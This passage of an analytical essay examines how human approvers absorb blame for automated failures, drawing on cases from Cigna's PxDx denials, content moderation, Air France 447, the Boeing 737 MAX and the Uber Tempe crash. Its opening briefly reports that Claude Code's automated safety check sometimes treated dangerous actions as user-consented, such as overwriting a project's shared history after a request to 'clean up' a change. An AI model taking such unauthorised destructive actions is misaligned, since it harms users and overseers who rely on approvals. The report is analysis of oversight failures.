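Auto mode reduces the number of approvals but keeps the human approver. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, because people can review five important commands more carefully than the hundredth prompt of the day, but it also leaves them responsible for the accidents likely to do the most damage.

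A user can appear to have authorised an action without seeing an approval prompt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in the earlier version, the automated check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. After an accident, the employer may also treat that instruction as consent.

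### Content moderation

Moderators at social media companies decide whether to remove posts that users have reported or software has flagged. They can mistakenly leave up a harmful post or remove a legitimate one. Unlike a developer using Claude Code, a moderator makes these decisions all day.

The most detailed account of content moderation is the journalist Casey Newton's 2019 report in *The Verge* on a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the contractor Cognizant employed moderators for Facebook. One moderator spent less than 30 seconds on each item and judged up to 400 a day. Auditors checked a sample of each person's decisions. Facebook wanted 95 per cent accuracy, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Moderators could lose their jobs over a handful of mistakes in a week.

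This accuracy score combines both kinds of mistake, so it isn't a catch rate. It also measures agreement with an auditor, who may be wrong or may read an ambiguous rule differently. The score is erratic when the sample is small. If auditors check 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right 95 per cent of the time in the long run will make three or more mistakes in the sample, and so miss the target, in about 46 per cent of weeks. A manager who disciplined moderators for missing the target would often be punishing them for chance variation in the sample.

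Even an error rate that sounds tolerable can produce a large number of errors. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business estimated that Facebook's moderators made around 300,000 mistakes a day. He based this on Facebook's figure of about three million items for review a day and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that moderators got more than one in ten wrong.

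Human review can still do a lot of good. In 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos without a person checking first, and set it to err on the side of removal. The *Financial Times* reported that YouTube took down about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly double the usual number, and reversed about half of the decisions that users appealed, up from less than 25% the quarter before. The missing reviewers can't explain the whole change, because YouTube had also made the software stricter, but it suggests that they had been preventing a substantial number of wrongful removals.

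Reversal rates cover only decisions that somebody challenged. People whose posts are removed have a reason to appeal, but someone harmed by a post that a moderator left up may never know that a moderator saw it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to say whether they used automation in restricting a post, and to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish indicators of accuracy and possible error for their automated tools, but the Act does not require an equivalent error rate for human moderators, so the two are difficult to compare. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million records from the first 100 days of the EU's public database of moderation decisions and found many of them inconsistent, which makes comparison harder still. X, formerly Twitter, had the most discrepancies.

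The Act also contains an approval rule for user complaints. A platform may not decide them solely by automated means, and must have suitably qualified staff supervise the decisions. The rule sets no minimum review time, so a platform could comply by giving its staff a few seconds per complaint, although regulators might well object.

Moderators are at most a partial moral crumple zone. Contractors discipline them for mistakes under rules and targets that the platform set, which leaves the platform a step removed from the people it pressures. But the public blames Facebook or YouTube rather than individual moderators. The Digital Services Act also places legal duties on the platform, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned transparency and the design of its paid verification badge, so it doesn't show who would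 answer for an individual moderator's error.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The American health insurer Cigna is a clearer example of professionals signing off on decisions in bulk. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and Cigna employs doctors, called medical directors, to do this. Their approval can harm the patient because they are approving a refusal to pay.

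When a doctor bills Cigna for one of the tests or treatments on a list, Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. The system pays the claim automatically if Cigna's policy accepts the combination, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director to sign the denial. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents the reporters reviewed, the directors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

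At that speed, all 300,000 denials would take doctors 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna disputes this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, which says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the company pays 94 per cent of these claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It describes the software as simple sorting that matches codes without artificial intelligence. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna said that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, with no more than 50 sent at a time. In a 2025 court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna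 called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. The figure therefore comes from documents that two news organisations saw, and no court has yet tested it.

Claims that the system pays automatically never reach the doctors, so the 94 per cent figure isn't their approval rate either. Neither Cigna's public rebuttal nor ProPublica's investigation gives the relevant figure, which is how often a medical director looks at a proposed denial and decides to pay instead.

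Cigna's best argument is that most of these cases don't need much thought. If a policy covers vitamin D tests only for certain conditions, and a claim lists none of the 200-plus accepted diagnosis codes, reading the patient's file may look unnecessary. The patient's doctor can correct the code and resubmit the claim. Cigna also points out that patients have already had the treatment by then, and that doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused claim.

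That argument works only if the codes describe the patient adequately. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 vitamin D test to investigate bone pain. The test confirmed that he was deficient, but Cigna refused to pay for it in a letter signed by a medical director. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Because the second doctor reviewed the appeal and still got it wrong, more time with the file would not have prevented every error.

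Neither one reversed denial nor the appeals can establish how often PxDx denials were wrong. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it would hear little about the errors its doctors missed. ProPublica reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denied requests for approval before treatment, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That success rate can't be applied to all PxDx denials, because the treatments are different and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

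### What the signature was worth

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying it. Requiring a doctor's review therefore protected patients by making small denials too expensive, and this protection depended little on how well the doctor reviewed the claim.

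Signing in bulk removed that cost, which made even small claims worth refusing. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve-damage test without review, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. In a presentation, the company estimated that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It also warned of "a negative customer experience", but went on to add the test. Cigna says that such savings go to its clients and customers, not its own profits, and some of the refused tests may well have been unnecessary.

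Former Cigna officials' accounts of the system's design are better evidence about motive than a statement issued after an accident. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that having doctors manually review each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Another former official who helped conceive the programme said executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it. On this account, Cigna needed its doctors' signatures to meet a legal requirement and wanted to spend as little as possible on getting them. Neither official's account suggests that it wanted the doctors to take the blame.

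Cigna's doctors also had reason to work quickly through cases that required judgement. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed requests that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. This work was separate from PxDx. Monthly spreadsheets from early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a limit.

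Each doctor also had a score. Cigna would not explain the calculation, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

A doctor who worked 160 hours in a month, all on cases rated at four minutes each, and spent an average of eight minutes per case would score 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the doctor would have to cut the average to about 5.7 minutes and get through 1,680 cases instead of 1,200. The formula does not measure whether the decisions were right.

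Day's managers put her on an improvement plan in 2020 that required a score of at least 70 per cent, and warned that she could lose her job. Working slowly had let her catch errors. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as medically unnecessary, but the patient's injury was to the hip. In another, the file listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

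Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that it forbids doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also argued that approving everything would be quicker, since denials take more work. Day and another former medical director said denying was quicker, because nurses supplied the wording in advance. The company's own letters and recorded calls strongly suggest that speed mattered. The immediate threat to Day came from checking too slowly, while an error she let through would probably have come to light only if the patient appealed.

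### Where the Cigna case stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the case led to an unusually direct ruling on what a doctor's signature means. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using the software to deny claims.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. A California statute also allows only a competent licensed physician or health care professional to deny requests on grounds of medical necessity. Drozd found that, on the facts alleged,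 the algorithm was denying the requests, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it.

At this stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true. He decided that, if they are, a doctor's click does not satisfy the plan or the statute. He did not decide whether the doctors spent 1.2 seconds or whether Cigna broke the law.

Drozd also narrowed the case. Three of the six named patients could not pursue their claims about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer testified in writing that the system had not processed their bills and the patients offered no evidence that it had. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, which Cigna says was because the patients could not point to anything in their plans that required it to pay. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties as plan administrator under the federal law on employee benefits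 and that it broke California's unfair competition law. The patients could therefore win by proving that no doctor properly decided their insurance claims, even if a careful doctor would also have denied them.

According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a fourth patient, Abdulhussein Abbas, dropped out on 12 August 2026, leaving only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had begun questioning witnesses. In the filing, the two sides proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone affected, and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses and documents.

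The evidence from those witnesses may show how long the doctors spent and how often they disagreed with the software, which routine inspection had not shown. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) covered 182 sample files and led to a fine of $8,500 for late decisions and faulty notices. Its only recommendation specific to PxDx was to move a paragraph in the denial letters. An examiner who checks whether each letter is complete and on time can easily miss that nobody read the file.

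Wrong denials first hurt patients, who paid the bill or spent months appealing, unless their own doctors absorbed the cost. The medical directors took some of the public blame. ProPublica named several of them and published their denial totals, and one had signed the letter that van Terheyden received. But the defendants in the California case are Cigna companies, and none of the medical directors is being sued there. Cigna has used the medical directors' signatures to argue that a doctor made each decision and that the company therefore followed the rules.

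## Who was blamed when cockpit automation failed

Airline pilots are much better placed to catch a machine's errors than doctors who sign insurance denials in batches. They train for emergencies, can overrule the autopilot at any moment, and are on board if something goes wrong. Even so, they miss errors in simulators and have often taken the blame for accidents in which automation played a large part. Elish's best-known example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. That example should be reexamined because a French court convicted the airline and the manufacturer in 2026.

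### How pilots and computers share control

In older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines ran from the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A330, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers work out how far to move each surface. The autopilot is separate and steers the aircraft when the pilots do not.

The flight computers follow sets of rules called control laws. Under "normal law", they override any command that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. For example, they stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, which is called a stall. If the computers stop receiving reliable data, they switch to "alternate law", which has fewer protections and no longer prevents a stall.

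Pilots therefore lose this protection when something has already gone wrong, and they have little practice flying without it. *Case Study Air France 447*, published by Code7700, a reference site for professional pilots, notes that crews learned the aircraft could not stall in normal law and did all their flying in normal law. Elish quotes a 1986 press report in which an aviation expert promised that the computers on an earlier Airbus, the A320, would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

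Regulators accept that an autopilot will sometimes fail or disconnect, and ask whether a pilot could take over in time. Engineers call this transfer of control a handoff. Elish reads US guidance to mean that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. In a typical test at cruising altitude, the test pilot notices a fault, waits three seconds and then has to recover safely. The guidance Elish cites is for small aeroplanes and did not apply to the A330, but US guidance for airliners includes a similar delay.

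Elish argues that regulators certify the autopilot as software, although in flight it works with a crew. If a bad handoff causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. This is somewhat overstated, because regulators also approve cockpit displays and crew training. But a three-second delay tests only whether pilots can take control of the aircraft in time, not whether they understand what has happened to it.

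### The pilot in command

A US federal rule, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld the rule, and that it has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over most of the flying.

The rule gives pilots power as well as responsibility. In an emergency, they may break the operating rules as far as they need to, whatever their airline would prefer. Few people who approve code or insurance denials have comparable freedom. The rule also doesn't settle who pays damages. *Brouse v. United States* (1949) arose from a mid-air collision. A federal court held that a military pilot flying on autopilot still had a duty to keep a lookout, but the defendant was the government, not the pilot.

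In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) trace the focus on pilots back to the earliest autopilots. Lawrence Sperry's device first flew successfully in 1913, and three years later the *New York Times* reported in a headline that a similar invention made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while its crew played cards and read books. Engineers were trying to make flying safer by removing human action wherever they could, while airlines reassured the public by advertising their pilots' skill and maturity.

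American legislators and judges fitted autopilots into the existing law of negligence and product liability fairly easily, so Elish and Hwang doubt that self-driving cars will cause a legal crisis. They object that people have looked for fault too narrowly, and want the designers of software and controls to be held responsible for how a system lets people intervene. Their history is good evidence of where blame went but weaker evidence that the blame was undeserved, since pilots do make serious mistakes.

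Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Elish accepts that automation has made air travel significantly safer, although better engines, weather radar and training also helped. Even if pilots take too much of the blame for the remaining accidents, that is not a reason to remove the autopilot.

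### The last four minutes of Flight 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed.

Shortly after 2 a.m. Greenwich time, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge at 35,000 feet. A few minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the computers switched to alternate law. The co-pilot who was flying said, "I have the controls."

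The flying pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within about ten seconds his colleague noticed that the speed readings were gone, but neither of them called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A cockpit screen showed a series of fault messages, but none clearly indicated that the speeds disagreed. The colleague read some of them out in no particular order, then saw that they were climbing and told him several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose a little, but not enough.

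The left-side speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the display had already recovered, and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The flying pilot increased the thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, just before the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was still stalled, but its measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning. When the flying pilot later pushed the nose down, as he should have done from the start, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A crew judging its actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. The two sidesticks were not linked,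 so neither co-pilot could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots had full authority to act and, at first, enough information. The BEA judged that the second co-pilot's instructions, though imprecise, would have been sufficient in the short term. But neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. They also had less than a minute between the autopilot disconnecting and the aircraft leaving its safe limits. The handoff would have passed a narrow test of the autopilot, since a pilot took the controls at once.

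### The investigators' report and the press

The BEA summarised the accident as a sequence of six events. The first was the loss of reliable speed readings, and the other five were things the crew did wrong or failed to do. The investigators attributed the crew's behaviour to training, the design of the warnings and poor use of reports from earlier incidents. They wrote that the accident showed "the limits of the current safety model", which assumes that any crew can steady the aircraft and quickly find the right procedure.

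They also found that Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes because of earlier incidents. The first aircraft received new ones on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. The European safety regulator had examined the icing problem and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

Elish argues that American news outlets reduced all this to a story about pilots who lost control. CNN's report began with a crew that did not know how to react and mentioned the known problem with the probes only in its second half. The American magazine *Flying* also led with the pilots' surprise and their "total loss of cognitive control". European headlines were more varied. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) gave both causes, while The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* reported that the sensors had left the pilots "helpless".

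The coverage fits Elish's argument less well than it first appears to. "Total loss of cognitive control" was the investigators' phrase, so reporters who used it were repeating part of an official finding. Elish also expects operators to be blamed in the first days after an accident, but the recorders lay on the seabed for nearly two years, and during that time nobody could know what the pilots had done. The detailed evidence against them came from the investigation. A journalist who faithfully reported the BEA's six events would have written a story mostly about pilot error.

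### Seventeen years to a conviction

The pilots were dead, and the criminal case was against Air France and Airbus. Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. According to a chronology from the Paris Court of Appeal (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, and appeal judges ordered a trial in May 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Prosecutors had argued against a conviction, but they appealed ten days after the acquittal.

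On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over a 2009 crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

The court listed its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* ("the faults established", 2026). Airbus had not provided a message that explained the failure in its first seconds. It had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident, and it had been slow to tell airlines about the danger. It had also kept loss of airspeed classified as "major". The court held that the next category up, "hazardous", would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had failed to learn from similar incidents they reported in 2008 and 2009.

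Both courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about causation. Presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the trial court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The appeal judges treated the pilots' errors as a consequence of poor information and training, and held that each corporate fault had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths.

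The companies made the serious counterargument that other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely, so the failure was survivable without a new message or better training. But the BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which should have warned both companies that the procedure was not working. It is reasonable to conclude that the companies' failures made the crash more likely. "Solely" makes more sense as a statement about who should answer for the deaths than as a claim that the pilots contributed nothing, since they ignored a stall warning for 54 seconds.

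Both companies said they would take the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) emphasises that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' original position. The court will not reconsider the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

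Airbus and Air France were each fined €225,000, the legal maximum. Together the fines were just under €2,000 for each person who died, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) puts each at a few minutes of the company's revenue. Compensation to the families is separate. In September 2026 a Paris court also fined the airline Swiftair €225,000 for a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). French courts are evidently willing to convict airlines, but the penalties can hardly deter a large company except by damaging its reputation.

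Some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executives faced charges. French law makes such cases difficult because, when someone causes a death only indirectly, prosecutors must prove a more serious fault to convict an individual than to convict a company. That rule helps keep criminal blame off employees, but it also protects the managers who made the decisions.

The pilots of Flight 447 were never a liability sink, but they are still a fair example of a moral crumple zone, because much of the public came to know the crash as pilot error and the companies cited that error in their defence. Danièle Lamy, who leads a victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said after the verdict that the pilots had been "rehabilitated".

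That took almost 17 years, and the pilots' side had unusual help from flight recorders, a public investigation and determined families. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) describes how the French pilots' union joined the case as a civil party, arguing that it was unacceptable to hold the crew solely responsible. A doctor's receptionist or a junior programmer who approves a bad AI output is unlikely to have any of this support.

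### The Boeing 737 MAX

Blame moved to the manufacturer much faster after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was near a stall. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know about the system they were struggling against.

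Boeing nevertheless drew attention to the crews in its first public comments. After the preliminary report on Lion Air, the company stressed that a procedure for this kind of fault already existed. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that pilots had not completely followed procedures in some cases. Sam Graves, a senior member of the US House transport committee, suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

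Blaming the pilots had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash. They were then flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and turned the motor back on.

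Boeing designed MCAS assuming that pilots would recognise a fault and start to correct it within about four seconds. House investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The BEA had questioned a similar assumption about pilots in 2012, after Flight 447.

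The second crash made it much harder to blame the crews. Two airlines had lost new aircraft of the same model within five months, and regulators around the world grounded it. The repetition suggested a problem with the aircraft, much as reproducing the Therac-25 fault had suggested a problem with the machine rather than with the operator in Tyler.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only individual US prosecutors charged. They accused him of misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, leading it to accept a manual that did not mention the software. His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about important changes to MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Forkner stood trial alone over a design that many other people had shaped, but he is not a clear case of a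 moral crumple zone, because he was neither flying the aircraft nor approving what the software did, and he could choose what to tell the regulator.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a settlement that deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots, and prosecutors accepted that senior management had not facilitated it. Later that year, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight. In 2024, the Justice Department concluded that the company had breached the 2021 agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. Under a new deal in 2025, Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion more, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

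The American case cost the manufacturer thousands of times as much as the French one but did not end in a conviction. Only $243.6 million of the $2.5 billion was a criminal penalty. About $1.77 billion compensated airlines that had bought the aircraft, and $500 million went to the families of the dead.

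## Who was blamed when driver assistance failed

A motorist using driver assistance does much the same job as an airline pilot on autopilot, but with far less training and time to react. The co-pilots of Flight 447 had less than a minute before their aircraft left its safe limits, while a driver may have two or three seconds.

The engineering society SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and responds to slowing traffic, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. Companies testing more advanced prototypes have often paid someone in the driver's seat to do the same.

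Supervising a car is harder in one respect than approving requests. A coding agent stops and waits for a click, but a car keeps moving, so a driver who does nothing in effect accepts whatever it does next. Without a prompt to decide, the driver has to notice a danger, realise that the car will not deal with it, and act. At 45 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in five seconds.

Like a human approver, a driver has a catch rate, which is the share of the car's mistakes that the driver corrects in time. Long stretches without a mistake probably lower it. After a crash, the law usually treats the person supervising the car as its driver.

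### Drivers who looked but did not act

In a 2018 study, Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues tested drivers on a track as they supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. The drivers followed another vehicle for about half an hour before it changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

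The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to cope. People on a test track may also assume that nobody would let them get hurt, so the rate on public roads could be lower. Even so, the result suggests that supervision takes more than watching.

Monitoring systems mostly track a driver's eyes and hands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, had 14 people drive a Tesla for a month and reported in 2024 that they triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention. Reminders became more frequent between the first week and the last, but the stronger warnings that follow an ignored reminder fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had apparently learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but this doesn't show that they had learned to supervise the system.

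Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has had to include a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h, it must alert a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. The warning should help when drivers look at their phones, but it would not have helped the 21 drivers who were already looking at the obstacle.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk when the car struck and killed her.

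In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before impact from the car's logs and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
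| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

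The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded Herzberg's previous positions each time it changed her classification. It predicted that an object classified as "other" would stay still, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

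By then, only hard braking could have prevented the crash. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second in such situations, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the danger or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert Vasquez that the wait had begun. When the second ended, the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

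Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a reputation to protect. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found that a standard model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

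Vasquez had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

That calculation covers what a driver could have seen and how quickly the car could have stopped, but not the hesitation that Victor and colleagues observed. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Some attentive drivers might have reacted too late, but looking away for five seconds at about 45 mph left almost no chance of reacting.

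### What investigators found at Uber

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both tasks to the driver, which let it run more cars. A tablet made recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it.

Uber had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on using phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Since managers usually checked only after someone reported a problem, more drivers were probably breaking the ban. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing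 on public roads.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The driver comes first in the ranking, although NTSB investigators also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. An employer can plan for a mistake that is typical of a job, and Uber did so afterwards. It put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second wait and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It cut the maximum test speed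 from 45 to 25 mph. Some of these changes took engineering work, but restoring the second person and watching the recordings did not.

### The decision to charge only the driver

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in damages suits. Local prosecutors decided whether to bring criminal charges. Because Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

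Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). Her lawyers said in *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) that she had only been listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and that her personal phone was on the passenger seat. They said she was looking at a work phone near her right knee because Uber required drivers to follow a constant stream of messages from headquarters.

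If that is right, Uber's instructions led her to look away from the road. But Vasquez first gave federal investigators a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet. The tablet's log showed no such use. The camera inside the car had also recorded her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive. Federal investigators took it to be her personal phone, but her lawyers say it was her work phone.

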